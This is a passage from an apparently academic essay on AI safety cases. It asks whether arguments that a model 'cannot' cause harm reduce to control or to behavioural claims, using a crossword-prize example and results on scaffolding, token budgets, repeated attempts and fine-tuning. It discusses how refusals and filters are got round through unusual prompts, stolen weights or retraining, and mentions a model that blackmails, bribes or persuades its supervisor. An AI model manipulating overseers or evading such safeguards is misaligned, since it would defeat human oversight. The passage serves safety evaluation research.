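If the newspaper switches off the filter on its website, its control argument becomes the claim that nobody can win the prize by using the model *on the website*. A reader running the model on a home computer could still give it a dictionary program and let it run all night. Removing the controls from one setting gives a claim about that setting, but an inability argument also has to cover what the reader can do at home.

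A supporter of the control view can answer that keeping the model on the website was also a control, and that without it the model could be anywhere. But the reader at home has also added a dictionary program and a night of computing. Sharkey and colleagues list guardrails as one of four things that determine a system's affordances. The other three are how widely people use the system, whether it is trained online, and what tools, interfaces and scaffolding it has. A developer could therefore remove every guardrail without giving the model any new tools.

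A more accurate version of the control view is that inability is the limit of control as a model gains every affordance it could realistically have. Removing the controls is then only part of reaching that limit.

The view also assumes that each control makes the harm harder to cause, so a system that is safe without controls is still safe when they are added. Manipulation is a possible exception. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that all employees who interact with a model are potential targets. A supervisor may catch a manipulative model, but the model could also blackmail, bribe or persuade the supervisor. If a model is harmless because it deals only with other software, assigning a person to watch it might make it dangerous.

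In such a case *r* is negative, and the setting with no controls is not the most dangerous one. Such cases are probably uncommon, since a supervisor will usually prevent more harm than they make possible. But because they can occur, an inability argument about manipulation has to cover supervised settings as well as unsupervised ones. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend direct tests that do this by using human participants in scenarios close to the real deployment.

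### Control as the inability of a larger system

Control arguments can also be reduced to inability arguments. Balesni and colleagues describe them as "a form of inability arguments" that accounts for the measures in place during deployment. Similarly, an engineer could say that a switch in a microwave oven's door controls the part that produces the microwaves, or that the oven is unable to run with its door open. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only in what the engineer counts as the system.

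AI developers have the same choice. Clymer and colleagues treat an AI agent and the classifier that monitors it as a single subsystem, and ask whether that subsystem could cause a catastrophe. They call everything a developer deploys a "macrosystem", which can include ordinary software and human staff as well as models. Sharkey and colleagues count a model's standing instructions and scaffolding as part of the AI system, because these can change what the model can do. In their example, a model with no hacking ability of its own may gain some if its instructions include the documentation for hacking software. DeepMind's reviewers drew a system of eleven components, including the people who assign the model's tasks and approve its work.

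If we define the newspaper's system as the model plus its filter, then the system cannot help anyone cheat, and the control argument about the model becomes an inability argument about the system. So although we can treat inability as a special case of control with no protective measures, we can also treat control as a special case of inability where the system includes those measures. Since both descriptions work, neither gives us a reason to think that control is the more basic idea.

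The reverse translation also has a weakness, because people can take the larger system apart. An oven will run with its door open if someone bypasses the door switch. Likewise, anyone who copies the model's weights can run it without the filter. If theft is realistic, the newspaper can no longer say that its system is unable to cause the harm in every realistic setting. It could count its locks and security staff as part of the system, but then the system would include most of the setting, and the claim would cover little more than the newspaper's own circumstances.

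## The view that inability is a claim about behaviour

The behaviour view takes "what a model could do" to mean what it would do under any realistic prompting, training or motive. It therefore treats an inability argument as a very broad trustworthiness argument. On this view, the gap between what a model did in a test and what it could do is smaller than it looks.

Suppose two models each solve 3 of the same 100 test clues. One answers every clue and gets 97 wrong. The other solves three and declines the rest. Their scores are identical, but a determined cheat would much rather have the second model. Treating a score as evidence of ability assumes some theory of what it means to be able to do the task, as Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*. They add that researchers usually leave this theory unstated, and that reported performance can depend strongly on it.

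Some recent papers define ability by behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test questions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model if the chance of a correct answer is effectively zero with the model's current parameters. If the crossword company applied such a definition to its test scores alone, it would rate the model that declines no higher than the model that fails.

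*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also defines a capability as measurable behaviour, but it separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs training to acquire. A safety case needs a distinction like this because anyone who finds the right prompt can use a latent capability.

### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin give a more detailed account. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition, and so does *Just aware enough* (2026), which is about how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems.

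They want the account to meet three requirements, one of which is reliability. A program that picks every word at random could in principle produce the right answer to any question, but it has almost no real abilities.

The account should also distinguish having an ability from showing it. An expert who can spot forged Ming vases may miss one in bad light, and a badly worded prompt may cause a model to fail at a task it can do.

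Finally, lucky successes should not count. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin point to real tests with the same problem. BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences shared. It did worse on examples that researchers designed to defeat the shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of questions that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

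The resulting definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the conditional analysis of model abilities, is that a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this reliably holds: *if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.*

"Trying" is their label for the "if" part, and it does not require a mind or a will. They suggest a behavioural test for it, in which the output should change when a part of the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when only other parts change. If a model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with a plus sign should not.

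In the crossword example, a different clue should produce a different answer, and the word "please" should make no difference. A model may well be trying and failing if its wrong answers vary with the clues, but it is not trying if it gives the same refusal to every clue.

The test doesn't always work. Harding and Sharadin accept that it cannot separate two explanations that predict the same outputs, and that researchers may have to look inside the model to decide between them. In some tasks, almost any change to the input matters. Cryptic clues are probably an example, since changing one word can change the answer.

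To evaluate an ability, testers would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and work out how often the rest succeed. The crossword model that answers everything succeeds in 3 attempts out of 100. The model that usually declines succeeds in 3 out of 3, but Harding and Sharadin warn against judging an ability from a narrow range of attempts. The company should conclude that it doesn't yet know how good this second model is, and look for conditions in which the model attempts more clues.

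### The model and its conditions

The definition depends on what counts as the model and what counts as a background condition. Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and the parameters, or weights, as the model. Their background conditions include the prompt, any content filter, the procedure for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model works with.

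They regard what counts as part of the model as largely a convention. They treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every evaluation, and they think very complex scaffolding makes a new model.

This distinction helps explain what different prompts do. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task instead of another. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it was already attempting.

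A model "can" do something if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, so "cannot" means that there is no such set. This definition suits a safety case because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, but testers can try only some of the possible conditions.

In other respects, this "cannot" is too weak for a safety case. A model that solves 3% of the clues it attempts doesn't solve them reliably, but it will sometimes succeed if a user can try many times. Harding and Sharadin recognise that for some harmful abilities even one success may be a concern, so the threshold for reliability has to vary.

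Harding and Sharadin's exclusion of lucky successes causes a bigger difficulty. Suppose the model has memorised an old prize crossword, and the newspaper reprints it by mistake. A reader could win with the model's help even though the model cannot solve crosswords. They would say the model has an ability specific to a setting where every crossword is an old one.

A model can also cause an outcome without attempting it. For example, a reader might be chatting to the model about trees when it mentions larches, and "larch" happens to be the one answer the reader still needs. An inability argument therefore has to rule out harmful accidents as well as successful attempts. This supports the behaviour view, because the developer has to show that an outcome would not happen, whether or not the model has the ability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to bring it about.

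### General and specific abilities

Harding and Sharadin's definition draws on an older debate about what people mean when they say that somebody "can" do something. Philosophers in this debate often distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racket and a ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from a court without a racket.

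Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks the specific ability to produce it in that deployment. In these terms, a control argument is that the model lacks a specific ability, while an inability argument is that it lacks the general one.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, argues that the difference is one of degree and depends on how many facts about the situation we hold fixed when we ask what somebody can do. A swimmer with a broken arm cannot swim if we hold the injury fixed, but she can if we ignore it. Developers make the same kind of choice when they decide which settings an inability argument covers.

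### If the agent tried

In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, when they would do it if they chose to. Later philosophers extended the idea to abilities in general and replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do some things without choosing to. This is the conditional analysis of "can", and Harding and Sharadin's account is a version of it. The analysis faces two well-known objections.

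One is that something may mask an ability, meaning that it stops the person from using it without taking it away. Jaster gives the example of a swimmer with cramp, who would fail if she tried to swim now. The simple conditional analysis therefore implies that she is unable to swim, but she has not lost the ability.

Adding "if nothing interferes" to the analysis would make it imply that everyone can do everything except when something stops them. This is because there are endless possible interferences, and all they have in common is that they prevent success.

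Jaster's own reply is better. On her account, a person has an ability if they succeed in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. The swimmer has the general ability despite one cramp because she usually succeeds.

Harding and Sharadin deal with masks differently, by requiring only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. This is the more cautious approach for safety. A model that solves crosswords with only one prompt in a thousand does badly across situations in general, but someone can cheat with that prompt every week.

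The other objection is that some people would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The man would succeed if he tried to take one, but he cannot bring himself to try. The conditional analysis therefore implies, wrongly, that he can take one.

Jaster replies that the relevant situations must include some in which the person forms the intention. If we hold the aversion fixed, there are none, so the person lacks the ability.

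Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan reply instead that the person must have some "practically available" action that would bring about the result if they tried it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, objects that the aversion might be unconscious, so the person could sensibly decide to take a sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that the reply is circular because, in this debate, trying to do something is just acting under another description, so asking whether somebody can try repeats the original question.

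Language models raise a similar problem. Developers often train them to refuse harmful requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the model able to do the harmful tasks but makes it try them less often. For example, people can often get round the refusals with an unusual prompt.

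They also consider an imaginary model whose training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Their definition might imply that this model can still produce hate speech, because it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Yet it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability.

To fix this, they suggest borrowing the idea of practical availability and measuring it by the probability that the model will produce text that counts as the action. This avoids most of the circularity, because a probability is not an ability. On the amended account, the model cannot produce hate speech *because* it would never try to.

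A model that always refuses is the best case for the behaviour view, because its inability consists entirely of a disposition. But Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so "cannot" applies only to the version that always refuses. Someone who stole the weights might train the refusals away, and an inability argument has to cover what the thief could do then.

Some philosophers go further and say that an ability is a disposition. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when struck, and on this view a person can swim if they are disposed to swim when they try to. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the proposal inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

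Even if the proposal is right, it does not make inability a matter of trustworthiness, because a disposition to succeed when trying is different from a disposition to try. In winter, a strong swimmer who hates cold water would still succeed if she tried to swim, but she is not disposed to try.

### A formula for tendencies and abilities

There is a mathematical version of the idea that abilities are a special case of tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that psychologists use to analyse test results. If a test-taker has ability θ (theta) and a question has difficulty *b*, then

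P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, so a test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty has an even chance of success. The number *a* sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Because *a* is always positive, more ability never lowers the chance of success in this formula.

Too much of a tendency, on the other hand, can be as bad as too little. Suppose that a newspaper deducts marks for wrong answers in its crossword. A solver who never guesses leaves gaps, and one who always guesses loses marks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit *b_l* and an upper limit *b_u*, and multiply two curves together:

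P(success) = σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when the tendency is too strong.

Suppose that *a* is 1, the solver's willingness to guess is 4, and the lower limit is 2. The first factor is then σ(2), or about 0.88. The second depends on how much guessing the scoring rules allow:

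| Upper limit *b_u* | First factor | Second factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| None | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |

As the newspaper reduces the penalty, the upper limit *b_u* rises and the solver's boldness does less damage. When *b_u* grows without bound, the second factor approaches 1 and only σ(a(θ − b_l)) remains, which is the standard formula for ability, with *b_l* as the difficulty.

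In practice, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a rescaled formula in which the chance of success is always 1 at the midpoint between the limits. The rescaling makes a large difference when the limits are close together. The solver's chance would be below 0.001 with an upper limit of 3, and about 0.94 with an upper limit of 10. But they prove that the rescaled formula converges to the same value as the original, which is 0.88 in this example.

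The result shows that, in this model, measuring a capability is a special case of measuring a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this result with the aim of helping researchers measure a wider range of propensities.

The result does not show that "cannot" means "would not". When the newspaper drops the penalty, the solver's willingness to guess affects the score just as an ability would, but it is still a willingness to guess. Similarly, the same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit even though they are different kinds of thing.

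Removing the upper limit also doesn't make anyone unable to do anything. In the formula, inability means that θ is far below the lower limit. For example, with an ability of −3 and a difficulty of 2, the chance of success is σ(−5), or about 0.7%. A trustworthiness claim would be about a different θ, measuring something like willingness to help cheats. The proof relates the shapes of two curves but doesn't provide a way to convert one of these quantities into the other.

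The experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also depend on separating ability from tendency. They studied four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, which they made easy so that a lack of ability would not hide the tendency. They then gave a dozen language models instructions that pushed each tendency to different strengths.

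The measured tendencies mostly followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. One exception was a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which remained reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge even when instructed to. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it either lacked the ability to follow the instructions or resisted them, but they could not determine which from their measure of tendency.

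They also tested whether tendencies help predict which questions a model will get right. They scored each prediction method by how often it ranks a success above a failure, so guessing scores 0.5. In one test, half the questions had no answer in the text provided, and the model had to recognise this. For models with neutral instructions, predictions based only on the abilities each question required scored 0.673 on average. Adding the four tendencies raised this to 0.693.

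On six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies improved predictions by 0.019 on average when the benchmark was new to the method, but made no clear difference otherwise. The gain is small, but it suggests that tendencies carry some information that abilities do not, which would be surprising if the two were the same thing.

### The best attempt and the actual disposition

The main objection to the behaviour view is that inability concerns a model's best attempt at causing harm, while trustworthiness concerns what the model is disposed to do. Jaster describes someone holding a firecracker and a lighter but too anxious to light the fuse. If we keep every fact fixed, including the anxiety, this person cannot light it. But when people ask what somebody could have done, they usually set motivation aside, and in that sense the person can light it.

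An inability argument also does not rely on the model's motivation. If unwillingness counted as inability, a developer could call any sufficiently reluctant model "unable" to cause harm, even if a different prompt or a little more training could make it dangerous.

A supporter of the behaviour view can reply that an inability claim covers both reluctant and eager models. In the notation from the first section, a trustworthiness claim about the probability of harm becomes an inability claim when D widens from the model's actual disposition to every disposition, and the settings and elicitation widen to match.

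This reply is correct about the probability of harm, but the wider claim is no longer about trustworthiness. It holds equally for a malicious model, so it gives no reason to trust the developer's model.

The two claims also need different evidence. The crossword model that answers every clue and gets 97 wrong provides some evidence that it cannot win the prize, and good evidence that it would help a cheat. The model that declines 97 clues provides some evidence that it would not help, but almost none that it couldn't. The company has to overcome this second model's refusals to find out whether it is able to win. To find out whether it is trustworthy, the company has to leave the refusals in place and see whether they continue when readers ask for help with the prize crossword.

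## How far "cannot" depends on testing effort

A model that attempts every task may still do much better with different software or more computation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anyone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not solve some of the games.

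An inability argument depends on a limit to performance that no realistic effort would raise. Testers can put in more effort by improving the scaffolding, allowing more computation per attempt, or making more attempts.

### Scaffolding

The same gap appeared in September with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and extra computation did not cause it. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

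| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did far better with the adapted setup and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum reasoning effort. On games it solved with both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapted one.

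Testers with only the standard setup could easily have thought they were near a ceiling, because going from medium to high effort added 16.2 points but the next two steps added only 4.5 and 3.4.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the setup mattered so much for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

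OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so the model had less help in the official test than when ordinary customers used it. But an inability argument has to cover anything that realistic users could do.

Outsiders can build better scaffolding too. The software project Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's open-source tools, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The project is promoting its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games.

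These gains are separate from those that come with newer models. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol has to cover whatever people might build around that model, but not its successors.

ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. That suits a league table, but a developer making an inability argument needs the setup that works best for its own model.

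### Computation per attempt

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how a model's hacking ability changes when it can use more tokens. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

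Testing with more computation need not be expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project between AISI and the AI security company Irregular, reports that models needed a limit of 50 million tokens, rather than 10 million, to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same amount to the success rate. The practical effect depends on how large that amount is. Suppose our crossword model solves 3 clues in 100 and needs to solve 90. If each doubling adds 15 clues, six doublings are enough, or 64 times the computation. If each doubling adds 3 clues, it takes 29 doublings, or more than 500 million times the computation. The model hasn't reached a ceiling in either case, but in the second, nobody could afford the computation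 needed to win the prize.

A safety case could therefore state its claim in terms of cost. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function of spending and suggests money as the natural unit for comparing agents with people. "The model cannot do this" would become "the model cannot do this for less than a certain sum".

Low token limits are most misleading for long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. These figures are rough, and AISI has checked the pattern only for hacking and software engineering. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped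 at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

AISI still uses a 2.5-million-token limit when it tracks time horizons, and acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffolding understate what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. These restrictions make the test useful for comparing models but weak evidence of inability, as with the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup.

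Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI estimated that, across models released over the previous year, hacking ability rose about 60% faster when tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that reuses last year's token limit may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated last year's.

### Where performance levels off

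More computation doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They raised the token limits well above the usual ones and let models submit answers repeatedly. They ran each task five times with models told how each answer had scored, and five times without that feedback.

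| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain (points) | Did scores level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for older models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models, but above the usual limit |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No |
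| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | For all models, within the usual limit |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

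HealthBench looks like the best case for a ceiling, since using 625 times as many tokens in one long attempt made almost no difference. When McFadyen and colleagues instead divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one answer passed a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. A user would benefit only if they could recognise the best of the ten answers, which someone without medical training might not manage.

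METR's researchers had a similar experience with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that they expected scores to level off quickly. Single attempts usually did, but the best score kept rising as the researchers added more attempts. A simple program can get these higher scores by running repeated attempts and keeping the best result, because agents on RE-Bench can usually see their own scores. The post adds that METR does not know the limits of this approach.

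The clearest sign of a real ceiling comes from tests on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyber attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that seven models tested on this attack and one other showed no levelling off, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues report results from five models, two of which levelled off on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, levelled off after completing most of the steps. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, which is the pattern an inability argument depends on.

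Even this is weak evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 could never do. McFadyen and colleagues used simple, general methods and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve. GPT-6 Astra also seemed to be nearing a limit on ARC-AGI-3 until the scaffolding changed.

If a model's score stayed low under every scaffold and budget that testers could devise, that would support the view that inability is a separate kind of argument, because the limit would seem to belong to the model. If scores keep rising with effort, every claim that a model "cannot" do something depends on how much effort an attacker will make.

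A supporter of the control view might count an attacker's limited budget as a protective measure, but the developer neither provides nor maintains it, and it weakens as computation gets cheaper. Either result is compatible with the behaviour view, since both are facts about what a model does under stated conditions, though neither shows whether the model would try.

### Many attempts

A small chance of success can become a large one if someone can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

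P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that the model completes the whole prize crossword correctly once in 10,000 attempts, so that *p* is 0.0001:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If *p* is above zero, the chance approaches certainty as the attempts continue. An inability argument about a model with published weights therefore needs a realistic limit on how often anyone could try. The newspaper could limit each reader to ten questions a day on its own website, but that would be a control.

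The formula counts a success even if nobody notices it. A cheat with 10,000 completed grids, one of them correct, still has to decide which to send in. This is easier with crosswords because the answers have to fit together, so a program can reject most of the wrong grids. Hacking is often similar, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

### What failed trials can show

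Now suppose that the company runs the model *n* times and it never succeeds. This doesn't prove that *p* is zero. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failures in a row, the company can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.3%. But if *p* were 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing a model only as often as an attacker could try it therefore gives very little assurance.

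To keep the chance of success over 1,000 attempts below 5%, *p* has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^1000 < 0.05, which gives p < 0.0000513

Since the upper bound is about 3/n, the company needs around 58,000 trials without a success. The number rises steeply if it wants a lower risk:

| Acceptable chance that 1,000 attempts succeed | Trials needed without a success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 |
| 10% | 28,000 |
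| 5% | 58,000 |
| 1% | 298,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 million |

At a 5% risk, the company needs about 58 trials for every attempt it expects an attacker to make. If each trial or attempt costs $10, as AISI's attempts did on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts spends $10,000 and the company spends about $580,000.

The calculation assumes that all trials and attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither assumption is quite realistic. A model may fail each time for the same reason, in which case repetition helps an attacker much less than the calculation implies. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

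Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests by choosing their attempts. If one prompt in 100,000 makes the model solve the crossword every time, a company that tries 10,000 prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Its bound on the *average* success rate would be correct but would not apply to a reader who found the prompt.

A new scaffold is a more serious problem because it changes *p* itself. For example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will complete all five about 0.24% of the time, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calculates. It would need about 410 attempts on average to succeed. But if a program can check each step and have the model repeat only the ones it gets wrong, the model needs an average of 3.3 tries per step, or about 17 in total. Failures without the program therefore don't show the upper limit of what the model could do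 with it.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first of six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in an OpenAI experiment that retained its reasoning and summarised its old messages. More trials on the official setup would have given testers a tighter bound on the chance of success under that setup, but not on the chance of success under OpenAI's.

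The bound is still useful for a stated setup. A company can use it to argue that readers with the newspaper's own app have less than a 5% chance of winning. To extend that claim to every realistic setting, the company needs a separate reason, such as a wide margin on easier tasks, to think that nobody will build something much better.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Training can also raise *p*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems that a program can grade, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives models new abilities or only makes rare successes common.

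*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* summarises both positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) are among those who think the training mostly brings out what a model can already do. A model that never produces a correct solution receives no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Trained models also tend to do better than their untrained versions with a few attempts at each problem, but worse with many. This suggests that the untrained model could already find the trained model's solutions, but less often.

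On the other side, Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that training can teach models to combine skills in new ways. Researchers on this side use artificial tasks that separate simple skills from combinations of them, and have found large improvements even when they compare the models over many attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* supports this second position with an experiment on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers invented four symbol systems with their own rules, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained the models on single operations and tested them on problems that required two to five. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. Training also made some models worse at skills they already had.

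The paper proposes defining incapacity by a threshold on *p*, the model's probability of solving a problem in one attempt. After 128 failures in a row, the 3/n rule puts *p* below about 0.023, and the paper classes any problem below that threshold as beyond the model. It classes a problem as within the model's abilities if *p* is at least 0.125, an average of at least one success in eight attempts. Problems between the two thresholds are transitional.

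A stated threshold is clearer than an unexplained "cannot", and it resembles the ε that a safety case uses for acceptable risk. But 0.023 is much too high for most safety cases. At that rate, someone with 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The five-step model, with its 0.24% success rate, has a 73% chance of failing all 128 trials, yet it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to 5%, the threshold must be about 450 times lower. A developer should therefore set the threshold based on how often attackers could try, and then work out how many trials it requires.

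The paper's own explanation of its results also gives the other side some support. It argues that training improved the individual steps, and that small improvements in each multiply. If the chance of getting each of five steps right rises from 30% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.24% to 17%. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the threshold. An attacker who could make only ten attempts would gain something new, but one who could make thousands might have succeeded even before the training.

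Researchers can test the remaining factual disagreement by giving trained and untrained models a very large number of attempts at the same problems. The untrained model may catch up on some problems but never on others, so each side could be right about different tasks.

If training only makes rare successes common, enough trials of the untrained model could reveal what training would bring out. This would favour the behaviour view's account of "cannot", because a model that can do something and one that can't would differ only in how often they succeed. A supporter of the separate-kind view could still separate the two, but the cutoff would depend on how many attempts an attacker can make.

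If training creates new abilities, the separate-kind view is stronger, because the untrained model lacked something that no number of attempts would supply. But the inability argument itself becomes harder to make, because even a million failed trials would be evidence only about the current weights, and someone with a copy could train the model further.

On the control view, a developer can deal with both possibilities by limiting attempts and keeping the weights secure. A developer who publishes the weights can do neither, and has to find out what further training could make the model do.

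## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one

An inability argument about published weights has to hold even after the model is fine-tuned, but with enough training almost any model could learn almost anything. If the crossword company published its model and a reader trained it for a year on ten million solved clues, the reader might end up with a champion solver, but might have done nearly as well starting from random weights. The result would show what a model can learn from ten million clues, but very little about the model the company released.

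An inability claim therefore needs a limit on the data, computation and skill that go into fine-tuning. One option is to allow any training that reveals an ability the model already has and exclude training that adds a new one. Clymer and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to check whether testers can "quickly" fine-tune a model to do the proxy tasks, but they don't say how quick that is.

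### Revealing and adding

Clymer and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, can fail to bring out an ability the model has because the examples are poor or the training run fails. Testers can respond with better examples, more examples or longer training. But these steps could also teach the ability to a model that lacked it, so the harder testers try to rule out a hidden ability, the more likely they are to add that ability themselves.

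The training method doesn't determine whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour a model can already reach, and creation as widening the range of behaviour it can reach. Training on good demonstrations can do either. Reinforcement learning may also only amplify existing behaviour if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

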